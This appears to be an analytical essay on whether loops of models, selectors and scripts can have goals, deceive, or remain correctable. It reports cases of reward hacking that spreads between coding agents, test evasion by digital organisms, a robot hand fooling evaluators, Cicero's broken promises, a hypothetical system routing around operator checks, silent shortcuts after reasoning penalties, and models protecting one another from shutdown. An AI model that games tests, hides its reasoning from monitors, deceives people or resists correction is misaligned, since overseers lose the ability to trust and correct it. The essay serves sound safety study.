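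The goal comes from the owner's question, and the script copies it into every prompt. The loop adds persistence. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning how good the available answers are, and that an agent is just an effective way to use them. Looking for a hidden motive in the model would therefore miss this danger.

### Objections to the argument

The owner in the story prevents the disaster by not running the code. One commenter replied, half joking, that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. Developers have since built such tools. For example, the command-line agents in Bhandari and colleagues' study routinely run the model's commands, so human reluctance is now much weaker protection.

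The model also has to be capable enough. Veedrac accepts that the script might crash, or might only place some unwanted orders. The script in the essay misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the calls that should write the code would receive a blank instead of the idea. For the takeover to happen, many calls would have to find and repair faults like this, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely that is.

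Another commenter objected that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. A request to measure a piece of wood to the nearest atom, for example, produces only a number. Veedrac answered that this request is safe because it leaves little freedom in what the answer can be. The argument therefore applies to open-ended requests, where the possible answers include plans and programs.

Commenters mainly disputed whether agency and optimising power are separate. One critic said they are clearly not independent, because an agent has to think while it carries out a plan as well as while it makes one. Veedrac replied that the imagined system also works out its actions one at a time, and that thinking of a good next action is still different from carrying it out. That distinction is real, since the walker's selector can rank moves that nobody makes. But the critic is right that choosing well in response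 to feedback is most of what makes an agent effective. If a model can already do that and lacks only a few lines of code to carry out its choices, describing it as a part with no agency is a little misleading.

This matters more for current models. The one in the story had no training as an agent, but developers now also train models on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as coding problems with tests, and reward them for succeeding. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this seems to make models both able and inclined to pursue goals over time. If they are right, the persistence of a 2026 agent may come partly from its weights, and we can't assume that the loop supplied it.

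### What the parts have and what the whole has

The fallacy of composition is to assume that a whole must have a property because all its parts have it, or must lack one because all its parts lack it. No single cell in a person's body can play chess, but the person may play well. Similarly, neither the actor nor the critic in reinforcement learning has the reward as its utility, but together they seek it.

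The parts can also have goals that the whole lacks. Suppose the walker starts midway between a red square and a blue square, and two selectors take turns choosing its steps. One always moves it towards the red square and the other always moves it towards the blue, so the walker goes back and forth and reaches neither.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, started the best-known argument about parts and wholes in a computing system. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the person, the rulebook and the notes together. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors,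 and would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Some defenders of the systems reply say that one head would then hold two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. That dispute is hard to settle because nobody agrees on a test for understanding. The systems reply is easier to defend for goals, at least in the sense Dennett or Kenton and colleagues give the word. If we move the red square, the loop changes direction, while the generator alone behaves as before. Searle could accept this and still deny that the loop really wants anything.

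Groups of people can also reach conclusions that none of their members hold, and the same can happen with groups of language models. Suppose the shop has three models review each draft message. They vote separately on each of three conditions, and the shop sends the draft if a majority agrees that it meets each one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
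| Is it legal? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it useful? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should we send it? | No | No | No | Yes |

The shop sends the message, although every reviewer thinks it fails one of the conditions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used voting problems of this kind to argue that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives List's definition of an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. On this view, a corporation can be an agent in its own right. Opponents reply that a collective has only the combined agency of its members. Together, the three reviewers probably don't meet List's definition, because they produce a verdict on each draft but have no lasting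 aim.

According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, safety properties also often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. In one incident, a hacking group got past safeguards by splitting an attack among several sub-agents. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which had models discuss moral dilemmas in groups of three, warns that tests of single agents can miss ethical problems that arise in groups.

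### Where the loop ends

If a whole loop can have a goal, it isn't obvious where the loop ends. The owner who asked for paperclips, the company that built the model, and the market that pays for both all helped cause what the script does.

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story about this problem, set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source ones. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear which AI system was responsible, or even how many there were.

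Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals instead of by their weights or hardware. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as one.

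This gives us a reason to stop before the market, since buyers and sellers want different things. It may also exclude the user, who wanted faster internet, not a crime. However, we cannot count the agents until we know their goals, which are often what we are trying to find out. Arbel and colleagues suggest a legal solution, a company that people own and AI systems run. They expect the companies that survive to have coherent goals, because an AI manager that shared control with systems pursuing other goals would risk losing the company's money and computing power. This would create boundaries that the law can use, but only if the managers can tell which other systems share their goals.

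Agents that look separate may also form a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for asking when a group of language-model agents acts like a single agent with a coherent goal. The framework could be applied to debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other. Debate depends on the models actually opposing each other, so it may fail if they pursue a shared goal.

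We can also look for the boundary by removing things. If the person who wrote the walker's scorer leaves, the walker still heads for the red square, so that person is a cause of the goal but not part of the loop. If we remove the generator, the walker stops, so the generator is part of the loop, even though another random generator would do just as well. This test includes too much, because cutting the electricity also stops the walker. We can add the condition that a part of the loop must respond to what the loop is doing. This excludes the power supply, which delivers the same current whatever the command is, but still includes a user who reads and approves each command.

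By this test, the loop's boundary can move during a run. The owner of the paperclip script is part of the loop while deciding whether to run it, but not once the script can continue without them.

### Chalmers's virtual entity

Chalmers considers several possible boundaries for a chatbot, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons for rejecting the obvious ones. One is the model, but it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently from one conversation to another. Another is the hardware, but a conversation may move between servers, and one server may handle many conversations. We might instead choose the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing takes place, but a chatbot service can switch models partway through.

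Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a series of runs that each inherit the conversation history of the one before. The thread is a virtual entity. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which exists across many machines but which a customer can still really use.

Chalmers avoids claiming that threads have beliefs and desires in the full sense. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, and quasi-beliefs work the same way. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls such states "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the apartment, and the selected walker presumably has one to reach the red square. This is close to Dennett's account of desire, but Chalmers doesn't claim it is a theory of real desires.

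Beckmann and Butlin object that a thread can't keep the same mind when the model changes. As a model writes, it stores internal results for each token and reuses them later. These results can include plans. For example, Claude planned the rhyme "rabbit" before writing a line of verse. A different model can't use these stored results, so it must compute its own from the text. If the switch came after the line's opening words, "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would contain two minds, one after the other.

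If the model moves to another server, it usually recomputes the results too. But the same weights and text give almost the same results, so the plan to write "rabbit" reappears.

This objection is convincing for plans that exist only in a model's activations. But a goal written in the conversation's text can survive a change of model, because the new model reads it. Whether a goal persists therefore depends on where the system stores it and which part of the system changes.

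| Where the goal is stored | New server | New model | New conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| The conversation's text | Persists | Persists | Lost |
| The activations | Recomputed | May be lost | Lost |
| The weights | Persists | May be lost | Persists |

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which philosophers ask which changes a candidate would survive. It notes that someone who says a reply "sounds like Claude" probably doesn't have a particular technical level in mind. An engineer has to be more specific. If a company replaces its model every few months, the goals that last will mostly be in its scorer and stored prompts.

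A thread can also outlast its quasi-desires. Congdon points out that they reverse at once if a user tells the model to act as a villain, even though the conversation history continues. Identifying the thread is therefore not enough to know which goals will remain after the next message.

### A boundary that includes the user

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a chatbot's character emerges from the conversation rather than existing inside the model. It forms as the user and the model each predict what the other will do.

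Keeling and Street compare this with two people playing a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. We could predict the game by attributing desires to the queen and the bard. But the players' minds explain it just as well, and better when someone breaks character, so we don't need to suppose that the characters have minds too. Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because the model has no coherent psychology apart from the character it produces.

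They also deny that the character exists only in the user's imagination, like Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who separately guess what a chatbot's character wants can both learn from its replies that they were wrong, but no behaviour from the volleyball would bring their guesses about Wilson together.

This is a good reply to the claim that users simply imagine the character. The contrast with the game is less convincing, because if agent training gives models lasting inclinations, as Arbel and colleagues think, a model may be more like a player than Keeling and Street allow. Their account also doesn't extend easily to an agent that runs unattended, because no user helps to sustain a character.

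### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

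When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

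An accepted cheat has passed a check and is also visible to other agents. To separate the effects of acceptance and visibility, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent, which was still a majority.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Their cheating may not be due to exposure, because in one team experiment 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced that first-round cheating to a sentence telling the agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

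The large networks provide better evidence. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. No selector had approved the cheats, so seeing them was enough to spread the behaviour. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 percent.

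Seeing a teammate's cheat could spread cheating by suggesting that it is allowed, or by showing an agent how to pass a test that every honest program fails. The large effect of the labels supports the first explanation, while the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Either way, rejecting a bad output protects less when other agents can still read it. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it discards the losing drafts. Vaid leaves to future work whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

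An accepted cheat in the record can bring out a model's tendency to cheat, but how strongly it does so depends heavily on the model's weights. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Another model, gpt-5.6-terra, cheated in 17 percent of cases without an accepted cheat in the record and in 58 percent with one.

Some of the tendency to cheat carried over to a second problem, which started with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The weights were identical, so most of the extra tendency stayed with the conversation, which fits Chalmers's choice of the thread.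 The effect did not appear in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These experiments show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team. They don't show that a team had a goal of its own, because each cheating agent wrote its own cheat. In the case of the three reviewers, by contrast, none of them held the verdict they reached jointly. To look for a shared goal, an experimenter could stop some agents from cheating and check whether the others compensate.

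## Deception when no part intends to deceive

Some orchids look and smell like female wasps. A male wasp tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen and carries it to the next orchid that fools him. An orchid has no nervous system, so it can't want the wasp to believe anything. But flowers that fooled more males left more seed, which is why the orchids look and smell as they do.

This is functional deception, in which a signal persists because it misleads its receiver. In intentional deception, something produces a signal in order to cause a false belief. The orchid deceives functionally, while a swindler with a new story deceives intentionally. A swindler who has kept the stories that worked and dropped the ones that failed does both.

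A loop that keeps some of a model's outputs and drops others can produce functional deception, as natural selection did among the orchid's ancestors. Whether the loop can deceive intentionally depends on what intention requires.

### A definition that looks only at behaviour

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and two colleagues defined deception with causal diagrams of the kind that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and test it on small games. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

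1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The signaller doesn't believe the claim.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. The definition uses the same test for intention as *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which is whether the agent would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

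In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

The signaller's best policy is to defend every time, and the opponent's best reply is to attack only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending, whereas retreating would bring an attack and only 1 point. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 points for retreating and would switch to the honest policy. It therefore defends to prevent the attack. The opponent holds back as it would against a strong signaller, so it has a false belief.

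The signaller defends regardless of its type, so nothing it does depends on being strong. By this definition, it doesn't believe that it is strong, which meets the third condition. By the same reasoning, it doesn't believe that it is weak either. A system that never keeps track of the truth can therefore meet this condition as easily as one that knows the truth and hides it.

The definition requires the bearer to be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, one that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The bearer doesn't need words, consciousness or an internal plan. An orchid doesn't qualify because a single flower would keep its shape even if wasps stopped visiting.

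### The argument that best-of-n cannot deceive

Suppose the shop now scores its drafts by approval. Customers rate each message just after reading it, and a reward model trained on old ratings predicts how they will rate new drafts. Customers like hearing that they are just in time for a bargain, so false deadlines score well, and with enough drafts most of the messages the shop sends are misleading. Someone might still defend the system as follows:

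1. Deceiving people requires intending them to have a false belief.
2. The base model intends nothing, because it only samples text.
3. The scorer intends nothing, because it only measures approval.
4. So nothing in the system intends to deceive.
5. So the system doesn't deceive.

The first premise holds for intentional deception but not for functional deception. A defender who insists on it can conclude only that the shop's system, like an orchid, deceives without intending to, and the customer has still been misled into buying in a hurry.

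The second premise confuses sampling with the computation that precedes it. Sampling picks a token from the probabilities the network has assigned, but any intention would have to be in how the network arrives at those probabilities. Some models do respond to whether they will be caught. *Why do models task game* reports experiments on task gaming, which means doing what earns credit instead of what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. A model that writes false deadlines out of habit would not show this dependence. The second premise is therefore a claim about a particular model that has to be tested.

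The third premise is probably true. A good reward model may have to predict that customers will believe the deadline, but it can predict that belief without intending customers to hold it.

Even if both premises about the parts are true, the fourth step leaves out people. If the shop's owner knows that false deadlines bring high ratings and keeps the system running for that reason, the owner intends to deceive and is using the system as a tool. Inferring that the whole has no intention to deceive because none of its parts does also has the same weakness as Searle's Chinese room argument, which prompted the systems reply.

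The loop as a whole meets two of the three conditions. The customer falsely believes that the offer ends tonight and would rate the message differently on learning that it doesn't. The loop doesn't believe the claim, since it would send the same message whether or not the offer was ending. Whether it meets the third condition, intention, depends on whether the shop keeps retraining its reward model. Suppose customers start giving every message top marks. With retraining, all drafts will soon score the same, the selector will choose at random, and misleading messages will fall back to the base model's rate. So the loop was sending them to get the ratings, and by this definition it deceives. If the reward model is frozen, the loop keeps sending false deadlines even though they no longer raise ratings, so it fails the condition.

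So the argument fails for a loop that still learns from its customers, if we accept a behavioural definition of intention. Someone who thinks intention requires a mind can reject that definition, but they would have to say whether the bare model has a mind, and saying that it "only samples" doesn't settle that.

The frozen loop is still functionally deceptive because its reward model retains a preference for deadlines, which it learned because earlier customers believed false ones and rated those messages highly. That history belongs to the preference and not to any single message, since each draft is new and has misled nobody before the shop sends it. If a programmer had instead added a bonus for the word "tonight" without looking at any ratings, the same messages would go out and mislead the same customers, but the preference would not have come from misleading earlier ones.

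### Organisms that stopped replicating

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear case of functional deception in software. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, Ofria needed to stop replication rates from improving. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

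Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test did not lead to their deletion. In the main environment, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of not doing it during the test. If it got through, it could then do the task in the main environment and replicate faster.

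Only the first trick requires the organism to tell the test from normal life. Repeating the test would help against the second, but not for long. Ten independent tests would let through only about one in 1,000 of the organisms that do the task half the time, but nearly half of those that do it 7 percent of the time.

None of these organisms meets the behavioural definition of intention. If Ofria had switched off the deletions, an organism that stopped when given the test inputs would have kept doing so. Over many generations the population might have lost this behaviour, so the population adapts rather than any individual in it.

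*Thoughts on solving deep deception* concludes that the deception belonged less to the organisms than to the test and the person running it. This explains well where the pressure came from, but the instructions for stopping were in the organisms' code. An organism moved to another computer would still have stopped when it received those inputs. The test produced a trait that the organisms then carried themselves, just as a fault in a scorer can shape the weights of a model trained on its scores.

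Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and, during the main experiment, deleting any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. He no longer relied on how organisms behaved in the test.

### The hand in front of the camera

A program judged the organisms, but people judged the agents that OpenAI and DeepMind trained in a 2017 experiment. A person's choices between examples of behaviour trained a reward predictor, which then trained the agent (Google DeepMind, 2017). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that one simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

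The pose persisted because the evaluators believed something false. But they had to review only about 0.1 percent of the agent's behaviour, and the predictor scored the rest. Most of the rewards that strengthened the pose must therefore have come from the predictor, which had learned the evaluators' mistake and repeated it when nobody was watching or being misled.

In this account, the robot's network need not represent a camera or an evaluator. A tendency to move the hand to that spot was enough if it earned more predicted reward than failed attempts to grasp. A network could also learn that the view from one direction matters. We could test this by moving the camera without further training. If the hand moved to block the new view, the network would be tracking what the evaluator sees.

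OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This corrected the evaluators' beliefs, so the pose no longer earned a reward. The training process could respond to that change, as the second notion requires, but a policy with frozen weights would presumably have kept its hand in front of the object.

### Cicero's promises

Cicero, a program that Meta published in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can promise one thing and do another. Unlike the robot, whose pose was a single signal that training had favoured, Cicero sent thousands of messages in ordinary English and had separate parts for deciding what to do and what to say.

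A planner chooses Cicero's intended moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, but the planner can choose again after a message has been sent. Cicero may promise to support Germany while its plan includes that support, then find a better move and leave Germany undefended. The language model's message matched the plan it was given, and the planner that later changed the plan does not write messages.

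Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI deception* that Cicero's record is much worse than that. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea and then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. A change of plan can't explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first. Training Cicero to write messages that fit its planned moves apparently didn't prevent it. One reason may be that a promise to defend England if someone invades doesn't contradict any move France is about to make.

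Cicero also had a selector. The paper that introduced Cicero describes a filter that removed candidate messages if the planner expected them to weaken Cicero's position, such as a message revealing an attack to its victim. Even if the language model had drafted only candid messages, the victim would not have been told about the attack. This is the clearest place in Cicero to look for deception that belongs to no single part, since the planner's goal was a successful attack, the language model included candid messages among its drafts, and the filter removed those messages because of how the victim would react.

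Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero broke its promises. They ran 24 games between copies of Cicero and 69 human players, who knew that some opponents were programs. Software extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves each player made.

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken promise | Messages the receiver thought were lies |
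|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 7.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but by the software's count Cicero broke its promises to people only about half as often as they did. Only about half of the broken promises the software flagged were real, and it missed betrayals of a general alliance in which nobody had named a specific move. The suspicions are even weaker evidence, because receivers correctly identified only five lies among the 2,276 messages between people.

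Wongkamjan and colleagues count a promise as deceptive if the sender changes plans without saying so, even without deceptive intent, because the receiver ends up with a false belief and acts on it. This definition is broader than either of the two notions. It includes cases where Cicero promises support and then replans without telling the receiver. The receiver is misled by accident, since nothing produced the promise in order to mislead or kept it because it misled.

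A second experiment suggests that such accidents helped Cicero little. In 180 games among copies of the program, only some copies could send messages. The best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with sending random old messages, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. If messages barely affect the result, a selector would gain little by favouring misleading ones. However, those games had no human players to fool, and they aren't evidence about the promise to England.

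### Harmless thoughts that combine

Cicero's parts were separate programs, so an inspector could at least read what passed between them. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) imagines the same problem inside a single AI system. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has acquired internal detectors that stop any thought resembling a plan to deceive.

The system sends instructions to a biology laboratory. It notices that very long instructions lead to long delays, and extrapolates that there is a small but unacceptable chance that the laboratory will be blocked for 200 years. The delays occur because human operators check the instructions. The system starts to work out which instructions cause delays, but whenever its reasoning gets close to the operators, the detectors stop the thought.

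Another process, which fixes stalled work, detects only that a line of reasoning keeps breaking off. It applies a general technique that has worked before, translating the problem into an abstract network of points and connections and searching for a solution there. Some of the points represent operators, and some of the numbers represent how carefully each operator checks, but the detectors have never processed problems in this form. The search returns a plan to send the long instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen much shorter requests. The system translates the plan back and acts on it.

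Developers want a system to take these steps in other work. It needs to fix stalled work, restate problems and search a network for a good route, and training it never to do so would severely limit it. Soares argues that the source of the problem lies outside the system. If deceiving the operators would help the system achieve its objective, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one in some way that its detectors don't cover.

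The final search is a simple selector that compares schedules by expected delay. The goal of getting past the operators exists only in the combination of that score with a map that happens to include them. The schedule it finds is closer to evasion than to a lie, but the run of short requests could well lead the operators to believe that the next one is routine.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think this way. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the system would turn to an elaborate network search when there should be a more mundane way round the detectors closer to hand. The objection to the story is fair, but it makes the problem worse, because a mundane route would be easier to find. Xu also thought that most people who want honest AI hope to train a system to report its own internal states, not merely to punish deceptive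 behaviour. Soares replied that some researchers at large laboratories seemed to be proposing punishment alone, and that honest reporting trained in a shallow way would fail in a similar way.

### A penalty that made shortcuts quieter

Training against visible signs of bad behaviour can select for concealment. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule adds 10 points, the penalty is 30, and the monitor catches one violation in four. The average penalty is 7.5 points, so each violation gains the agent 2.5 points on average, and training favours violations. If further training makes the agent harder to catch and the monitor detects only one violation in ten, the average gain rises to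 7 points. Baum points out that in this situation, more training makes the system less safe.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published in October, describes an example that Google produced by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

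Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common during the run. If shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model therefore wrote much less about shortcuts but still mentioned most of them. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such talk.

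The model may have learned to hide what it was doing, or training may have kept the silent attempts and so made the model quieter without it ever aiming to hide anything. The figures easily fit the second explanation. At the start, 11.2 percent of shortcuts were already silent, so there was something to select. If a filter kept silent shortcuts at 4.5 times the rate of openly discussed ones, the silent share would rise to 36.4 percent in a single round, without any change to the attempts themselves.

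Models also commonly leave the real cause of an answer out of their reasoning when there is no penalty for stating it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that some models, asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, answer yes both times and give a plausible argument for each. The likely cause is a bias towards "yes" that the written reasoning never mentions, and this omission may not be an attempt to conceal the bias. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13 percent in one released model and 0.04 percent in another.

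Whether the model could have hidden its shortcuts on purpose depends partly on how well it controls its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control in the leading reasoning models of the time. That finding may not apply to this run, which used a Google model. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model. The model may well have been able to hide its shortcuts deliberately, but this doesn't show that it did.

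The two readings predict different behaviour after training. Suppose we tell the final model in its prompt, credibly, that nobody will read or grade its reasoning. A model that was hiding its shortcuts no longer has a reason to and should mention them more often, while a model that only had a habit of not mentioning them should mention them as rarely as before. *Why do models task game* shows that a model's beliefs about oversight can change how it behaves, so an increase would not be surprising, but the published figures don't include this test.

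The figures do support functional deception. The model's silence about its shortcuts grew because the grader read the reasoning and did not penalise shortcuts that the reasoning left out. Because this selection happened during training, the silence is now in the weights and would carry over to any other loop that used them.

### Comparing what the selector kept with what it rejected

Run-time selection doesn't change the model's weights, so testing the model for honesty can miss the problem. An inspector who samples the shop's base model will still find that 1 percent of drafts are misleading and may reasonably call them mistakes. Asking the model whether it intends to deceive customers won't help either, because it can truthfully answer no.

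The evidence is in the drafts that the shop didn't send. Suppose it draws 100 drafts for each message and the scorer always prefers misleading ones. After 100 messages, we can expect the following:

| | Drafts | Misleading if the scorer prefers them | Misleading if the scorer is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | about 63 | about 1 |
| Rejected | 9,900 | about 37 | about 99 |

The same base model wrote the sent and rejected drafts in response to the same prompts, so a difference between them can't be due to some customers asking harder questions. An inspector would only need to read a few hundred of the 9,900 rejected drafts to show that misleading ones are rare among them. The comparison works whether or not the scorer is readable, and whether or not anyone intended the result.

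This works only if the shop stores its rejected drafts, and best-of-n systems need not keep them after picking a winner. The inspector also needs better information than the scorer had. Someone who compared kept and rejected clips of the robot hand from the same camera angle would have repeated the evaluators' mistake, but a side view would have exposed the mistake at once.

If the model misleads in every draft, comparing sent and rejected drafts won't reveal the fault because both groups look equally bad. Only a test of the model itself will show it. The shop's model comes close to misleading in every draft after a few rounds of training on its own sent messages. It is then useful to compare the current model with an older copy of its weights, much as Ofria caught his organisms by comparing them with their ancestors.

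Finding the selector's preference also suggests how to remove it. Sahbane and colleagues tried two methods in their games. The first trains the signaller as though its action couldn't affect the other player's decision. In the game of attack and defence, the signaller learned the honest policy. In a second game, it earned points only by telling the other player which of three numbers to bet on. There it learned nothing, because the training ignored all influence on the other player, including the influence of honest advice. The second method checks each new policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. It found the best honest policy in both games, but it had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only when there are few.

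As a middle option, the shop could score each draft by how a customer would rate it after learning when the offer really ends. Helpful messages would still win, and a false deadline would lose its advantage. *Deep Deceptiveness* lists two ways to avoid the problem. One is a change of this kind, so that deception no longer serves the system's objective. The other is to ensure that the system never combines its harmless parts in a way that deceives, which would require the developers to understand all the ways those parts can combine.

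## Corrigibility of a part and of the whole

A corrigible agent cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
3. repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage;
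4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

The conditions for corrigibility were meant for a single agent that maximises one utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. In a loop of model, search and selection, one part may meet a condition while another part, or the whole loop, fails it.

Weights can meet the first condition in that a model may reliably respond to a stop request by stopping. But the program that runs the model may ignore that response or call the model again. A selector receives only candidates to rank, not stop requests, so the most we can require is that it doesn't rank plans higher for avoiding a stop.

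It is also hard to tell from the parts whether the whole loop is honest with its programmers. Only 1 percent of the drafts from the shop's base model are misleading, yet the selector can make most of the sent messages misleading. If those messages went to the shop's engineers instead of its customers, the loop would be deceiving the people who are supposed to correct it.

A system reports a broken safety measure only if the model detects the fault and proposes a report, the selector keeps that proposal, and the program delivers it. A selector that scores drafts only on task progress will drop the report whenever another draft advances the task.

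The last condition is about systems that don't exist yet, so it applies mainly to the loop over time. A model that would stop when asked can still write a script that keeps running after the model stops. In a loop of several models, how each one responds to the others' shutdown also matters. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another, more often when they had information that other models were present.

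### Compliant plans under a completion score

Suppose a base model writes plans for a long job, and 99 percent of them leave its operators free to interrupt. The other 1 percent include a step that avoids interruption. A selector draws 100 plans and keeps the one its scorer rates most likely to finish the job.

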